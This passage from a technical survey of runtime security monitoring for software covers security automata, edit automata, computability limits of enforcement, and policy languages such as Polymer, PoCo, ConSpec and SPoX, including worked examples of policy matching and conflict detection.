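The number of states in an automaton does not measure how hard such guards are to compute. In an extreme case, a policy could assign a number to every computer program and allow a program to open file n only if program number n eventually halts. Schneider's definition of a security automaton admits this policy, with one state and a transition for each permitted n. No monitor can enforce it, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Schneider's general security automata can therefore recognise policies that no code can, while automata with finitely many states and simple guards recognise fewer policies than code does.

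### What any monitor can compute

Computability also limits what monitors can do compared with other means of enforcement. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) compare analysing a program before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, and rewriting it in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. They model a program as a Turing machine that writes each of its events on a tape for the monitor to read. They define a policy as a division of programs, not traces, into good and bad. For most of the policies discussed here, a program is good if every trace it can produce passes a test, which they call a detector.

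A static analysis must accept or reject a program in finite time, before the program runs. It can enforce exactly the decidable properties, those for which an algorithm always gives the right answer. Whether a program halts within 100 steps is decidable, because the analysis can simulate 100 steps on every input the program could read in that time. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever writes to the boot sector of the disk, because such an algorithm could also be used to solve the halting problem.

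A monitor can enforce the boot sector policy by waiting until the program is about to make a forbidden write. Hamlen and colleagues list four conditions for policies that a monitor enforces. The first three amount to Schneider's requirement that the policy be a safety property, with the detector judging each execution. The fourth is that an algorithm can decide, for any finite beginning of an execution, whether the detector accepts it.

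Schneider left the fourth condition implicit, and Hamlen and colleagues credit it to Mahesh Viswanathan. The policy that a program must eventually halt shows why the condition matters. In their model, the first event of every execution contains the program's full text. An all-knowing detector could read this text and immediately reject any program that will run forever, so the policy satisfies the first three conditions. A real monitor cannot do this because it is itself a program.

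The policies that meet all four conditions are the co-recursively enumerable (coRE) ones. For such a policy, an algorithm can identify any violating program in finite time but may run forever on a compliant one. One such algorithm runs the detector on longer and longer prefixes of all the program's possible executions and stops when the detector rejects one. Every decidable policy is also coRE, so a monitor could enforce any policy that static analysis can, by running the analysis when the program loads.

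This last step requires the monitor to have the program's text. In *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring*, Ligatti (2006) objects that firewalls and many other practical monitors lack it. Hamlen and colleagues themselves say that existing monitors make only superficial use of the text.

Rewriting can enforce some policies that are not coRE. A rewriter must always produce a program that satisfies the policy, and if the original program already satisfied it, the new one must behave equivalently. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and the policy requires a program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor would have to compare two executions that might differ only after an arbitrarily long time. A rewriter can change every request for a directory listing so that the result omits the secret file, without determining which programs would have violated the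 policy. Programs that ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. However, no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program halts on at least one input.

Hamlen and colleagues also found that no real monitor can enforce some coRE policies, because it would detect the violation too late. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. The program may signal that it has finished with the resource, and the service then lends it to someone else. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor detects the violation only when two programs already share it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the program signals that it has finished, whether it will ever use the resource again, which is another form of the halting problem. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that monitors can enforce the policies that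 are both coRE and enforceable by rewriting.

Turing-complete policy code can reach the upper limit set by the fourth condition. If an algorithm can decide whether to accept each finite trace, a policy author can write it in PSLang or Polymer, and the monitor can run it given enough memory. But neither language ensures that policy code always reaches a decision. The code may loop forever at some event, in which case the monitor neither allows nor refuses the event. ConSpec's loop-free updates remove one obvious way for this to happen.

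A simple policy language can enforce some undecidable policies. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will violate the boot sector policy, but its monitor has one state and only compares an address with a fixed range. The rule against sending after a file read is undecidable in the same sense, and its monitor needs only one bit of memory. Monitors avoid the undecidable problem because they do not have to predict the program's behaviour.

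### Which published policies need unbounded memory

Several well-known policies need surprisingly little state. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors called shallow history automata, which store only the set of events they have allowed so far, without their order or number. They are strictly weaker than security automata. If a policy allows the traces abcd and badc, a shallow history automaton must also allow abdc, because it stores the same set after ab as after ba. It also cannot enforce the counting policy, because that policy's two events give only four possible sets.

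Fong nevertheless shows that these automata can enforce four policies from the security literature:

- *Chinese wall.* This is the rule about competitors' data that is difficult to write in SPoX.
- *Low-water-mark.* A program's trust level falls when it reads less trustworthy data, and it may not write to anything above its current level.
- *One-out-of-k authorisation.* A program must stay within one of k classes of application. A browser may use the network, an editor may open the user's files, and both may use temporary files and the console. A shell may use the console and start other programs.
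- *Assured pipelines.* Each data object must pass through a series of procedures in a permitted order.

Shallow history automata are finite-state, as Ligatti describes them, only if the number of possible events is finite. Fong allows infinitely many events, so the stored set can grow without limit. The result shows that these policies can be enforced without a full record of the order of events, but it does not show that a fixed amount of memory is enough.

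Most of these policies need only a small memory, because the monitor need not store the whole set. In the one-out-of-k example, it only needs to store which classes the program still fits. At first all three are possible. Using a temporary file leaves browser and editor, and a network connection leaves only browser. Enumerating the combinations gives five states. For the Chinese wall, the monitor needs to store at most one company for each group of competitors. With ten groups of five companies, each group has six possibilities, including "none yet", so there are 6¹⁰ states for each adviser, but ten small integers can store the current one.

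| Policy | What the monitor must store | States |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only to email ports | Nothing | 1 |
| No send after a file read | Whether a read has occurred | 2 |
| Low-water-mark, one program, four ranked levels | The current level | 4 |
| One-out-of-k, three classes | The classes that still fit | 5 |
| Chinese wall, one adviser, ten groups of five | One company per group | 60,466,176 |
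| Assured pipeline | The progress of each object | Finite per object, no overall limit |
| No call to b while a is running | The number of unfinished calls to a | No limit |
| Release each lock as often as acquired | The nesting of the locks | No limit |
| No user input in database queries | Every string the user has entered | No limit |

The first policy in the table comes from Ligatti's examples for Polymer, and Hussein and colleagues wrote the last two in JavaMOP. The rule about b and a is Fong's example of stack inspection, in which a program's rights depend on which of its method calls have not yet returned. Java and Microsoft's .NET both use this mechanism. If a method can call itself, the monitor has to count the unfinished calls, and the argument about reads and sends applies again. But the Java virtual machine already keeps a stack of these calls, so a monitor that can read the stack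 needs no counter of its own.

Stack inspection cannot replace an execution history, however. Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), call the existing mechanisms "inherently partial", and Fong proves one of their limits with a policy that forbids operation *b* once operation *a* has occurred. After *a* returns, the stack holds no record of it. The rule against sending after a file read has this form, so a two-state automaton can enforce it but stack inspection cannot, even with unlimited stack depth.

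Chamseddine Talhi, Nadia Tawbi and Mourad Debbabi later defined bounded history automata, which limit the monitor's memory directly, and classified policies by how much history the monitor must keep. With finitely many kinds of event, a history of fixed size has finitely many values, so no limit is large enough to enforce the counting policy. Such comparisons also depend on what counts as an event. Fong notes that if each event included its position in the trace, the set of stored events would show their order, and a shallow history automaton could enforce every policy that a security automaton can.

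The policies in the table are not a representative sample, because Fong was looking for policies that fit a small memory, and Hussein and colleagues for ones that show what JavaMOP can do. The examples do suggest that policies that need unlimited memory exist, but that most either match nested operations or track a growing collection of objects or strings. Guards that perform computation seem to be needed more often. Ligatti argues that policies grow more complex as engineers respond to attacks and user complaints, and gives the example of Java applets, small programs that a browser downloads. The first version of the Java Development Kit confined all applets to a sandbox. After users objected, version 1.1 confined only unsigned ones. The monitor then had to check cryptographic signatures, but did not have to remember more about what an applet had done.

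## What a monitor can do besides stopping the program

A policy that only sorts traces into allowed and forbidden ones doesn't specify what the monitor should do about the forbidden ones. Schneider's monitors always respond by halting the program. Halting an email client whenever it receives spam would enforce the policy but make the client useless. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, therefore modelled a monitor as a machine that takes the sequence of actions the program attempts and outputs the sequence that actually takes place.

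They compared four kinds of machine:

- A *truncation automaton* lets each action through or halts the program. This is Schneider's security automaton under a later name.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop an action and let the program continue.
- An *insertion automaton* can halt the program or add actions of its own, but cannot drop a single action.
- An *edit automaton* can do all of these.

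Suppose a policy requires a log entry immediately before any send that a program makes after reading a file. The program attempts FileRead, Send, Close.

| Automaton | Possible output | Response to the send |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | FileRead | Halts the program |
| Suppression | FileRead, Close | Drops the send |
| Insertion | FileRead, Log, Send, Close | Adds the missing log entry |
| Edit | FileRead, Alert, Close | Drops the send and alerts the user |

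All four outputs obey the policy, and the policy gives no reason to prefer one of them.

In a later definition, Ligatti reduced the edit automaton to two operations. Its transition function is δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}), where A is the set of actions and · means "no action". If δ returns an action, the monitor outputs it and then reads the same input again. If δ returns ·, the monitor discards the input. To let an action through, the monitor outputs a copy and then discards the original. To halt the program, it discards everything from then on.

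### Enforcement with and without delay

Whether edit automata can enforce more than safety properties depends on what "enforce" means. A monitor is *sound* if everything it outputs obeys the policy. Bauer and colleagues call enforcement that requires only soundness *conservative*. It is easy to achieve, since a monitor that halts every program before its first action is sound for any policy that allows the empty trace. Their stricter notion, *precise* enforcement, also requires the monitor to output each action of an allowed trace unchanged as the program produces it.

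If the program may do anything, edit automata can precisely enforce only safety properties, just like monitors that can only halt. Neither can determine whether a later event will make a forbidden trace acceptable, and precise enforcement does not let edit automata delay actions until this is clear. Knowing something about the program in advance can help. For example, if every program signals its end with a special stop event, the monitor can wait for that event and then release any resource the program still holds.

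Ligatti relaxed the timing. Under *effective* enforcement, an allowed trace must come out the same, or equivalent to the original, but the monitor may output its actions late. His example is a cash machine whose software must log each withdrawal before and after it pays out. The policy allows only complete withdrawals, so it forbids the trace logBegin(20) but allows logBegin(20), dispense(20), logEnd(20). It is therefore not a safety property. An edit automaton enforces it by holding actions back:

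| The software attempts | The monitor outputs | The monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| logBegin(20) | Nothing | logBegin(20) |
| dispense(20) | Nothing | logBegin(20), dispense(20) |
| logEnd(20) | All three actions, in order | Nothing |

If the software attempts dispense(40) at the second step, the monitor halts it and no money leaves the machine.

The same method works for every *infinite renewal property* that allows the empty trace, provided that an algorithm can decide which finite traces are allowed. With Γ again as the set of allowed traces, Γ is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

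σ ∈ Γ ⇔ σ[..i] ∈ Γ for infinitely many i.

The monitor releases the actions it holds whenever the trace so far is allowed. This happens infinitely often on an allowed infinite trace, so the monitor eventually releases every action. If the infinite trace is forbidden, it happens only finitely often, and the output stops at the last allowed point. Every safety property is a renewal property. The definition of renewal places no condition on finite traces, so if all programs eventually end, edit automata can enforce any policy that meets the other two conditions.

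A policy that every opened resource must eventually be closed falls outside the class. A program might always open the next resource before closing the last one: open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on. It eventually closes every resource, but at least one is always open after it starts, so the monitor would hold back an allowed trace forever.

Holding actions back also partly solves the problem of Schneider's shop, which takes payment and may never deliver. In a market example by Bauer and colleagues, an agent takes apples and pays for them, and the monitor outputs the two actions only as a pair. If the agent pays for three apples, browses and then takes them, the output is browse, take(3), pay(3). If the agent takes three apples and then browses without paying, the monitor issues a warning and the apples stay where they are. Neither side can lose out, but the monitor still cannot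 make anyone complete the sale. This is only conservative enforcement, because the monitor reorders a purchase that was already valid.

The theory assumes that the monitor can pretend an action has happened. This is easy with the cash machine, because `dispense` returns no value for the software to check. It is harder in another of Ligatti's examples, where the monitor holds back writes to a file until the file contains a copyright notice. Whenever the program reads the file, its length or its modification time, the monitor has to return what the program would get if the writes had taken place. The pretence fails for email, because a monitor cannot hold back a message and also wait for the reply to it. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have. Ligatti concludes that practical monitors cannot enforce many of the renewal properties.

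### Labelling spam

Polymer's largest test was a policy of about 1,800 lines for email clients. Its designers ran it on Pooka, a client with about 50,000 lines of code, which they did not have to inspect or change. One component, `IncomingMail`, logs all incoming mail and puts "SPAM:" in front of the subject of any message that a spam filter has flagged. It responds to three kinds of event:

| Event | Suggestion | Effect |
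|---|---|---|
| The client fetches mail, by any of ten library methods | `OKSug` | The fetch goes ahead, and `result` then writes the messages to the log |
| The client asks for a message's subject | `ReplSug` | The client receives the subject that the policy supplies, with the label if the message is spam |
| The client is about to exit | `InsSug` | The monitor closes the log and asks the policy again, which now has no objection |

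A monitor that can only halt the client could do none of this. It cannot write log entries, so unless the client keeps its own log, the monitor would have to stop it at the first message. It could keep unlabelled spam off the screen only by ending the session. Even the code in a PSLang policy would not be enough, because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, neither PSLang nor Naccio lets a monitor replace a whole call with its own return value.

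Yet Ligatti classifies the complete email policy as a safety property, so in the formal sense a halting monitor could enforce it. "No spam subject reaches the client without a label" is a safety property, and a monitor that kills the client at the first spam message enforces it effectively. The monitor must leave traces unchanged only when the program already obeys the policy, and Pooka does not label its own spam. Under the theory, labelling the subject and killing the client are therefore equally acceptable. Much of the practical value of a richer response lies in how the monitor handles programs that break the rule, which a classification of enforceable properties does not measure.

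### The argument that policies must be code

Ferguson, Albright and colleagues hold that policies that can only permit or deny are not expressive enough in practice. In *Composition of Atomic-Obligation Security Policies*, they present PoCo, a policy language published in 2019. They build it around *obligations*, which are actions that a policy requires the monitor to attempt, such as logging a bank transfer or asking the user to confirm before a program deletes a file. Obligations may have side effects that nobody can undo, such as a dialogue box or a call to a remote server. Policy writers specify them in a Turing-complete language, so a policy may run forever, which Ferguson and colleagues accept for the sake of expressiveness. They also rewrote Polymer's email policies in PoCo, in 1,138 lines.

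Their case suggests a general argument for imperative policies:

1. Some policies need a response other than allowing or refusing an event.
2. No fixed list of responses would cover these policies, so responses need general-purpose code.
3. The rule and the response depend on each other, so an author must write them together, in the same language.
4. Policies must therefore be code.

`IncomingMail` is enough to establish the first premise. The second is less certain, because a restricted language could offer keywords for dropping an event, logging it or asking the user, and these would probably cover many real policies. But they would not cover a spam filter that each user can customise, so some responses do need code.

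The conclusion depends on the third premise. Confirming a deletion looks like a good case for it, because the monitor cannot decide about the deletion until it has shown the dialogue box and received an answer. But the user's answer is itself an event, and a rule can refer to it without containing the code that asks the question. In the style of ConSpec:

```
SECURITY STATE
    string approved = "";

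AFTER bool yes = Dialog.confirmDelete(string f) PERFORM
    yes  -> { approved = f; }
    !yes -> { approved = ""; }

BEFORE File.delete(string f) PERFORM
    f.equals(approved) -> { approved = ""; }
```

This rule forbids any deletion that the user has not just approved. The code that shows the dialogue box can be in any language, and the rule holds even if that code is wrong. If the code tries to delete a file without asking, or is not installed, the monitor refuses the deletion.

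Ferguson and colleagues also want the monitor to act on the user's answer, which the rule does not require. If the user says yes and a different policy then blocks the deletion, nobody has broken the rule, but the question was pointless. PoCo deals with this by making the dialogue and the resulting decision a single *atomic* obligation, which the monitor carries out either completely or not at all. The policy fixes the outcome by calling `setOutput`, and no other policy can change it afterwards. A rule that only forbids events cannot require the monitor to act on the answer. So the third premise fails for the prohibition but has some force for the duty to act on the answer.

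### Three ways to separate the rule from the response

Hamlen and Jones separate the rule from the remedy most sharply. A SPoX policy contains only the rule. A rewriter may also accept code that suggests a remedy, such as rolling the program back to an earlier state, but this code is not part of the policy and nobody has to trust it. For example, under the rule against sending after a file read, the remedy for a blocked send might be to report the incident over the network. The report is also a send after a file read, so a verifier that checks the rewritten program against the rule would reject the program. If the remedy were part of the policy, as in PSLang, the verifier would have no independent statement of the rule to check the program against.

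So far this is a design more than a working system, because the SPoX prototype can only terminate the program. The prototype also uses a cruder check, which rejects any inserted operation that matches a pattern in the policy, even if the rule would allow it at that point. A roll-back that reads a saved copy from disk could fail this check, although the rule permits reading at any time. Hamlen and Jones leave a more precise verifier to future work. Even a perfect verifier would establish only that the remedy obeys the rule, so it would accept a roll-back that restored the wrong version of the user's files.

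In JavaMOP, a policy author can change the Java handler without changing the formal pattern. The handler may halt the program, skip the event, let it proceed or run any Java code. Because the code is unrestricted, it can contain part of the rule, as in the Chinese wall policy by Hussein and colleagues. Their grammar only identifies data that an adviser reads during one of the adviser's own method calls, so the handler runs at both permitted and forbidden reads. The handler then checks whether the data belongs to a competitor of an earlier client, and either halts the program or records the new company. Readers therefore can't tell from the grammar alone which reads the policy allows.

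Polymer instead separates choosing a suggestion, which happens in `query`, from bookkeeping, which happens in `accept` and `result`. `query` is ordinary Java code that chooses both the verdict and the response. In `IncomingMail`, it determines whether the subject needs a label and builds the new subject line. Polymer's division makes policies easier to combine, but it does not produce a separate rule that someone could read or verify.

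### Responses that trigger rules, fail or collide

A monitor's own rule may apply to the actions it takes in response to a program. In Ligatti's code for the cash machine, when `logEnd` arrives, the policy actually calls `logBegin` and `dispense`, and Polymer checks these calls like any others. The policy sets a flag to mark them as its own, but in the published listing `query` never reads the flag. As published, the code therefore treats the inserted `logBegin` as a second withdrawal that starts during the first, and halts the machine at the end of every correct withdrawal. Ligatti's policy for copyright notices avoids this problem by checking a similar flag first, but then the policy no longer checks what its own response does.

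In extreme cases, a policy rules out every response a monitor could make. Hamlen and Jones describe a policy that forbids a Java program from having more than one value on its evaluation stack, where the virtual machine keeps intermediate results. Basic arithmetic violates this policy, and so would any check that a rewriter inserted to enforce it.

Two policies that are harmless alone can also trigger each other in an endless loop. Ferguson and colleagues imagine one policy that logs every network connection to a file and another that records every file write in a database over the network.

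A monitor's response can also fail. The cash machine policy works only if the calls it held back complete normally once it releases them. If `dispense` fails after `logBegin` has gone through, the log contains the start of a withdrawal that never took place. Ligatti suggests catching such errors and keeping the program running until the monitor has made all the insertions. This would help with a software error, but not when the machine has run out of banknotes.

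When several policies respond to the same event, their responses may conflict. If two Polymer policies propose different return values for a call, the standard way of combining them raises a security exception. `IncomingMail` also shortens long subject lines. If a separate policy did this and the two were combined in the standard way, a spam message with a long subject would cause an exception, even though both policies only tidy the text. Hussein and colleagues find that only three of the sixteen ways to pair JavaMOP's four kinds of response are free of conflict: both policies halt, both skip or both proceed.

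One way to combine the responses of several policies is to add another policy that takes those responses as its events. Suppose one policy skips all system calls, and another halts any program that uses both the network and the file system, counting any system call as file use. If the first policy has already skipped the call, the second doesn't need to halt the program. The policy author can write this rule as a formula over the two policies' responses, so in this case a declarative rule can govern the responses as well.

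PoCo lets every policy vote on an obligation before the monitor runs it. Since the obligation is arbitrary code, the policies vote on an approximate graph of the calls it might make. A policy that protects the file `secret.txt` has to vote against any obligation that opens a file whose name the analysis could not determine, so it may block a harmless logger. The policies cannot vote on each call as it happens. Ferguson and colleagues prove that no monitor can both run obligations atomically and let other policies react to every event inside them, because any such reaction would interrupt the obligation.

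Vetoing an obligation can also undo the rule it was meant to enforce. This can happen when two of PoCo's example policies are combined. One requires the user to confirm every attempt to open a file, and the other forbids pop-up windows within 100 seconds of the last one. Suppose the program shows a pop-up and tries to open a file ten seconds later. The second policy votes against the confirmation window, and by default one vote is enough to block it. PoCo then discards the whole obligation, including the code that would have refused the file if the user said no. Unless a policy has set a different outcome, PoCo carries out the original event, so the file opens without confirmation. A separate rule like the one for deletions would refuse the file because the user hadn't confirmed it, and the program would have to wait until the monitor could show the window.

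## Which questions about a policy can be answered before it runs

Neither PoCo policy in the last example is wrong by itself, so an author who tested each one separately would never see the file open without confirmation. It would be better to find such errors before installing the policies. An author might want to ask four questions:

- Does the monitor reach a decision at every event?
- Can the policy ever allow a particular event, such as a send? If not, it may contain a typing error.
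- Do two rules conflict? They may give different results for the same event, or together rule out an event that each allows by itself.
- Is policy A at least as strict as policy B, so that B allows every trace that A allows?

Whether an algorithm can always find the answer depends on the notation:

| Question | Finite automaton | Context-free grammar | Turing-complete code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor always decide? | It always does | It always does | Undecidable |
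| Can the policy ever allow a send? | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Do two policies together rule out every send? | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Is A at least as strict as B? | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For a finite automaton, the second question only requires a search. The search starts at the initial state, follows the arrows, and checks whether any state it reaches has an arrow for a send. With n states and k kinds of event, this takes at most nk steps.

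The middle column applies to patterns like JavaMOP's grammar for balanced locks. Such a grammar is declarative but can still be hard to analyse, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of grammars whether one allows everything the other does. Aktug and Naliuka give this result as an example of why policy matching severely restricts the power of a policy language.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem covers whether a PSLang or Polymer policy can ever allow a send, because the answer depends only on what the policy code does. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

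A short construction shows why. Take any program P and write this policy, again in the style of PSLang:

```
BEFORE Net.send() {
    run(P);
}
```

Suppose a policy's monitor runs an arbitrary program P and then allows a send. If P never halts, the monitor never reaches a decision. A tool that could determine for every policy whether it ever allows a send would therefore solve the halting problem.

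It would not be enough to ban code that runs forever. In the next policy, `haltsWithin` simulates P for a given number of steps, so it always finishes:

```
BigInteger reads = 0;

BEFORE File.read() {
    reads = reads + 1;
}
BEFORE Net.send() {
    if (!haltsWithin(P, reads)) violation("too early");
}
```

This monitor reaches a decision at every event, but it allows a send only if P halts and the monitored program has already read enough files. No algorithm can determine for every P whether the policy ever allows a send, so none can determine for every P whether the policy is at least as strict as one that forbids all sends.

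### Matching a contract against a policy

Aktug and Naliuka designed ConSpec so that a phone could compare policies before installing an application. In their scenario, a company sells an application called Weather, which sends one text message each morning to request a forecast. Weather comes with a contract, written in ConSpec, that describes what it may do. The user, Alice, has a policy that no application may send more than five messages a day. Policy matching means checking that Alice's policy allows everything the contract allows.

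If we ignore the daily reset, the contract is:

```
SECURITY STATE
    int sent = 0;

BEFORE SMS.send() PERFORM
    sent < 1 -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

Alice's policy is the same, except with `sent < 5`. If we count only the values that `sent` can reach, the contract has two states (0 and 1) and the policy has six (0 to 5).

To compare them, a matching algorithm builds a *product automaton*, whose states are pairs (c, p) of a contract state and a policy state. The algorithm starts at (0, 0) and, at each pair, checks every event that the contract allows. If the policy also allows the event, the algorithm moves to the pair of next states. If the policy forbids it, the trace so far plus this event is a counterexample. The contract matches the policy if the algorithm visits every reachable pair without finding a counterexample.

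| Pair | Contract on a send | Policy on a send | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Allows it, moves to 1 | Allows it, moves to 1 | Continue at (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Forbids it | Allows it | Nothing left to check |

The search reaches only two of the 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. The contract matches, so the phone can run Weather without a monitor.

Now suppose that the contract promises at most five messages and the policy allows only one:

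| Pair | Contract on a send | Policy on a send | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Allows it, moves to 1 | Allows it, moves to 1 | Continue at (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Allows it, moves to 2 | Forbids it | Counterexample: Send, Send |

The counterexample is a trace that the contract allows but the application might never produce. For example, a cautious developer may promise at most five messages for an application that always sends one.

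An application whose contract fails to match the policy can still run on the phone with a monitor. Aktug and Naliuka's other example, HappyBirthday, sends a message to every contact who has a birthday that day. Its developers cannot know how many messages this will be, so their contract does not match Alice's policy. The phone therefore adds a monitor, which halts HappyBirthday if it tries to send a sixth message. The monitor's checks add running time that a successful match would have avoided.

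Matching could also reveal that a policy would disable something the user needs. *Enforcing IRM Security Policies*, by Jones and Hamlen, describes a SPoX policy meant to stop the email client Columba from spreading viruses. Among other things, the policy forbade Columba to start external programs, which disabled its spell-checker. Jones and Hamlen discovered the reason only when they investigated. If Columba had come with a contract that listed the call that starts the spell-checker, matching would have produced that call as a counterexample.

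#### The cost of matching

For a contract with m states, a policy with n states and k kinds of event, the search takes at most mnk steps. This bound assumes that each state and event lead to at most one next state, as in ConSpec. If the policy were nondeterministic, the search would have to track sets of policy states, of which there can be 2ⁿ.

The bound mnk can be very large, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the contract and the policy each have 20 boolean variables, there are 2⁴⁰ pairs of states, or about a trillion. But the search may reach only a small fraction of them. With limits of 1,000 messages in the contract and 5,000 in the policy, there are 5,006,001 pairs, but the search visits only 1,001 because both counters rise together.

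Another approach is to let a solver search for a counterexample without listing the states. Hughes and Bultan, in *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, do this for XACML, an XML language for access control rules. To check whether policy A is at least as strict as policy B, their tool writes a Boolean formula that is satisfiable if and only if A is not, which means that A permits some request r and B does not:

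A(r) ∧ ¬B(r).

A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a Boolean formula true, then either finds such a request or shows that none exists. Solvers can take exponential time in the worst case, but they often handle formulas with far more combinations of values than a tool could list. Hughes and Bultan also use this method to check whether a combined policy preserves the properties of its parts.

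### What each language feature costs

Aktug and Naliuka list 14 features of a policy language and mark which ones monitoring, matching and static analysis can each handle. Monitoring checks the program's events as they happen, matching compares a contract with a policy, and static analysis checks before the program runs that its code obeys the contract. The list includes features that ConSpec lacks, such as object references in the security state.

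| Feature | Monitoring | Matching | Static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: one object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope: one run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope: all runs of a program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scope: all programs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Booleans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bounded integers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bounded strings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Object references | Yes | No | No |
| Lists | Yes | No | No |
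| Unbounded integers and strings | Yes | No | No |
| Assignments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local variables | Yes | No | No |
| Conditional branches | Yes | No | No |
| For-loops | Yes | No | No |

Monitoring can handle all 14 features, while matching can handle eight and static analysis can handle four. ConSpec's restrictions on these features are therefore useful only if someone intends to analyse the policy, and an author who only wants a monitor gains nothing from them.

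Static analysis can answer the fewest questions before a policy runs because it has to account for the application as well as the policy. The application is ordinary code, so its behaviour is hard to predict even when the policy is simple.

Unbounded integers can make matching undecidable, even without loops. Marvin Minsky showed that a machine with two unbounded counters can carry out any computation if it can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether it is zero. A ConSpec policy with unbounded integers could simulate such a machine by storing the counters in two variables and the number of the next instruction in a third, then carrying out one step per event. Whether the policy ever forbids an event could then depend on whether the machine halts. `MAXINT` prevents this by making the number of states finite.

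Object references cause a related problem, because a program can create any number of objects. Aktug and Naliuka write that conditions on objects in the program's memory make matching undecidable, but that a monitor can easily check such conditions. ConSpec's guards can look up fields of these objects, so a policy author who wants matching to work has to avoid that part of the language.

Some tasks marked "No" in the table are still possible. An author can replace a branch on a boolean with two guarded updates, and a loop over a list of at most ten items with ten copies of its body. If all values are bounded, matching remains decidable after these changes, but the automaton may be very large.

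### Finding conflicts in SPoX policies

In SPoX, two edges conflict if they match the same event in the same state but lead to different next states. An author can easily write such edges by accident, as a policy that Jones and Hamlen wrote for the file-sharing client XNap shows. It is meant to stop users from downloading without sharing anything in return, by halting the program if downloads would exceed uploads by more than two. The variable `s` stores the difference. As printed, the policy has these edges:

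| Event | `s` before | `s` after | Values of `i` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | `i` | `i+1` | −2,147,483,646 to 2 |
| Upload | `i` | `i-1` | −2,147,483,646 to 2 |
| Download | 2 | `#` (violation) | |

When `s` is 2 and the user starts another download, two edges match. The edge in the first row leads to 3, and the edge in the last row leads to a violation. Jones and Hamlen intend the violation to take effect, and it does if the rewriter gives violations priority. Under Schneider's definition, however, an automaton rejects a trace only when it has no next state, and here it can move to 3. No edge starts from 3, and in the full SPoX language an event without a matching edge leaves the state unchanged, so the user could then download any number of files. Ending the range for downloads at 1 would remove the conflict.

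*Disambiguating aspect-oriented security policies* (Jones and Hamlen, 2010) presents an algorithm that detects conflicts of this kind automatically. It combines Boolean satisfiability, linear programming and a test for whether a regular language is non-empty. The grammar of SPoX, detailed in *Cheko* (Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar, 2011), suggests why the algorithm needs all three.

- *Boolean satisfiability.* Event patterns can contain `and`, `or` and `not`. The algorithm has to determine whether any combination of basic conditions satisfies both patterns.
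- *Linear programming.* Edges can contain arithmetic, and patterns can compare integers. For the XNap policy, the constraints are s = i, s = 2 and −2,147,483,646 ≤ i ≤ 2, and i = 2 satisfies them all.
- *Regular languages.* Patterns can test strings against regular expressions. If one edge matches file names of the form `.*\.exe` and another matches `report.*`, both match `report.exe`. The algorithm can find such a string by building the product of two finite automata, one for each expression, and searching it for a pair of accepting states.

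Jones and Hamlen tested the algorithm in case studies on policies for several existing security systems, and report that it was useful for debugging those policies. They observe that the bugs are often conflicting instructions for the same program operation. But a policy without conflicts may still be wrong. For example, a typing error could make the XNap policy allow 20 extra downloads instead of two without making its edges inconsistent.

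### Removing needless checks

When the policy is an automaton, a rewriter can also work out in advance which checks the monitor will never need. SASI does this when it simplifies the copy of the automaton at each instruction. It uses partial evaluation, which computes the parts of a program that depend only on information already available. Erlingsson and Schneider illustrate it with a policy that requires a routine to push exactly one value onto the stack before it returns. The automaton is in state 0 before the push and state 1 after it. Their example routine squares a number, pushes the result and returns.

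| Instruction | Transitions left | Code that the rewriter inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0 → 0, 1 → 1 | None |
| Push | 0 → 1 | Halt if the state is 1, otherwise set it to 1 |
| Return | 1 → 1 | Halt if the state is 0 |

The check before the return is also unnecessary if the program can reach the return only through the push, because the state cannot be 0 there. SASI keeps the check because it analyzes one instruction at a time, without tracking how the program got there. Erlingsson and Schneider decided against a broader analysis because it would have added complicated code to the trusted computing base. Their partial evaluator has only about 1,600 lines.

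No algorithm can always tell whether a check could fail, so SASI removes only the checks it can easily show will never fail and leaves the others in place. Any unnecessary checks that remain slow the program but don't make it less safe.

The savings can still be large. Sun's Java security manager performs its checks at fixed points, even when they are certain to succeed, for example because the component is trusted. SASI's rewriter can omit such checks. Using measurements from Naccio, Erlingsson and Schneider suggest that omitting them might make some realistic applications up to four times as fast.

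Partial evaluation also works on ordinary code, but a tool that runs a loop in advance may never finish. A SAL policy has no loops of its own, so the rewriter always finishes simplifying the automaton if the platform functions return.

### Analysing one policy instead of all policies

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but a particular program can still be analysed. The Polymer policy against sending after a file read is written in a Turing-complete language, yet a programmer can see at once that its methods finish and that it stores a single boolean. A tool can also analyse many such policies if it is allowed to sometimes return "unknown" or raise a false alarm.

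#### Types and effects

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, use a type system to find conflicts between policies written in an early design for Polymer. The type of each policy contains two sets of actions. The regulated set R contains the actions that the policy watches, and the effect set E contains those that it may suppress or perform itself. Two policies may run in parallel only if

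R₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅ and R₂ ∩ E₁ = ∅,

so neither policy may interfere with actions that the other watches.

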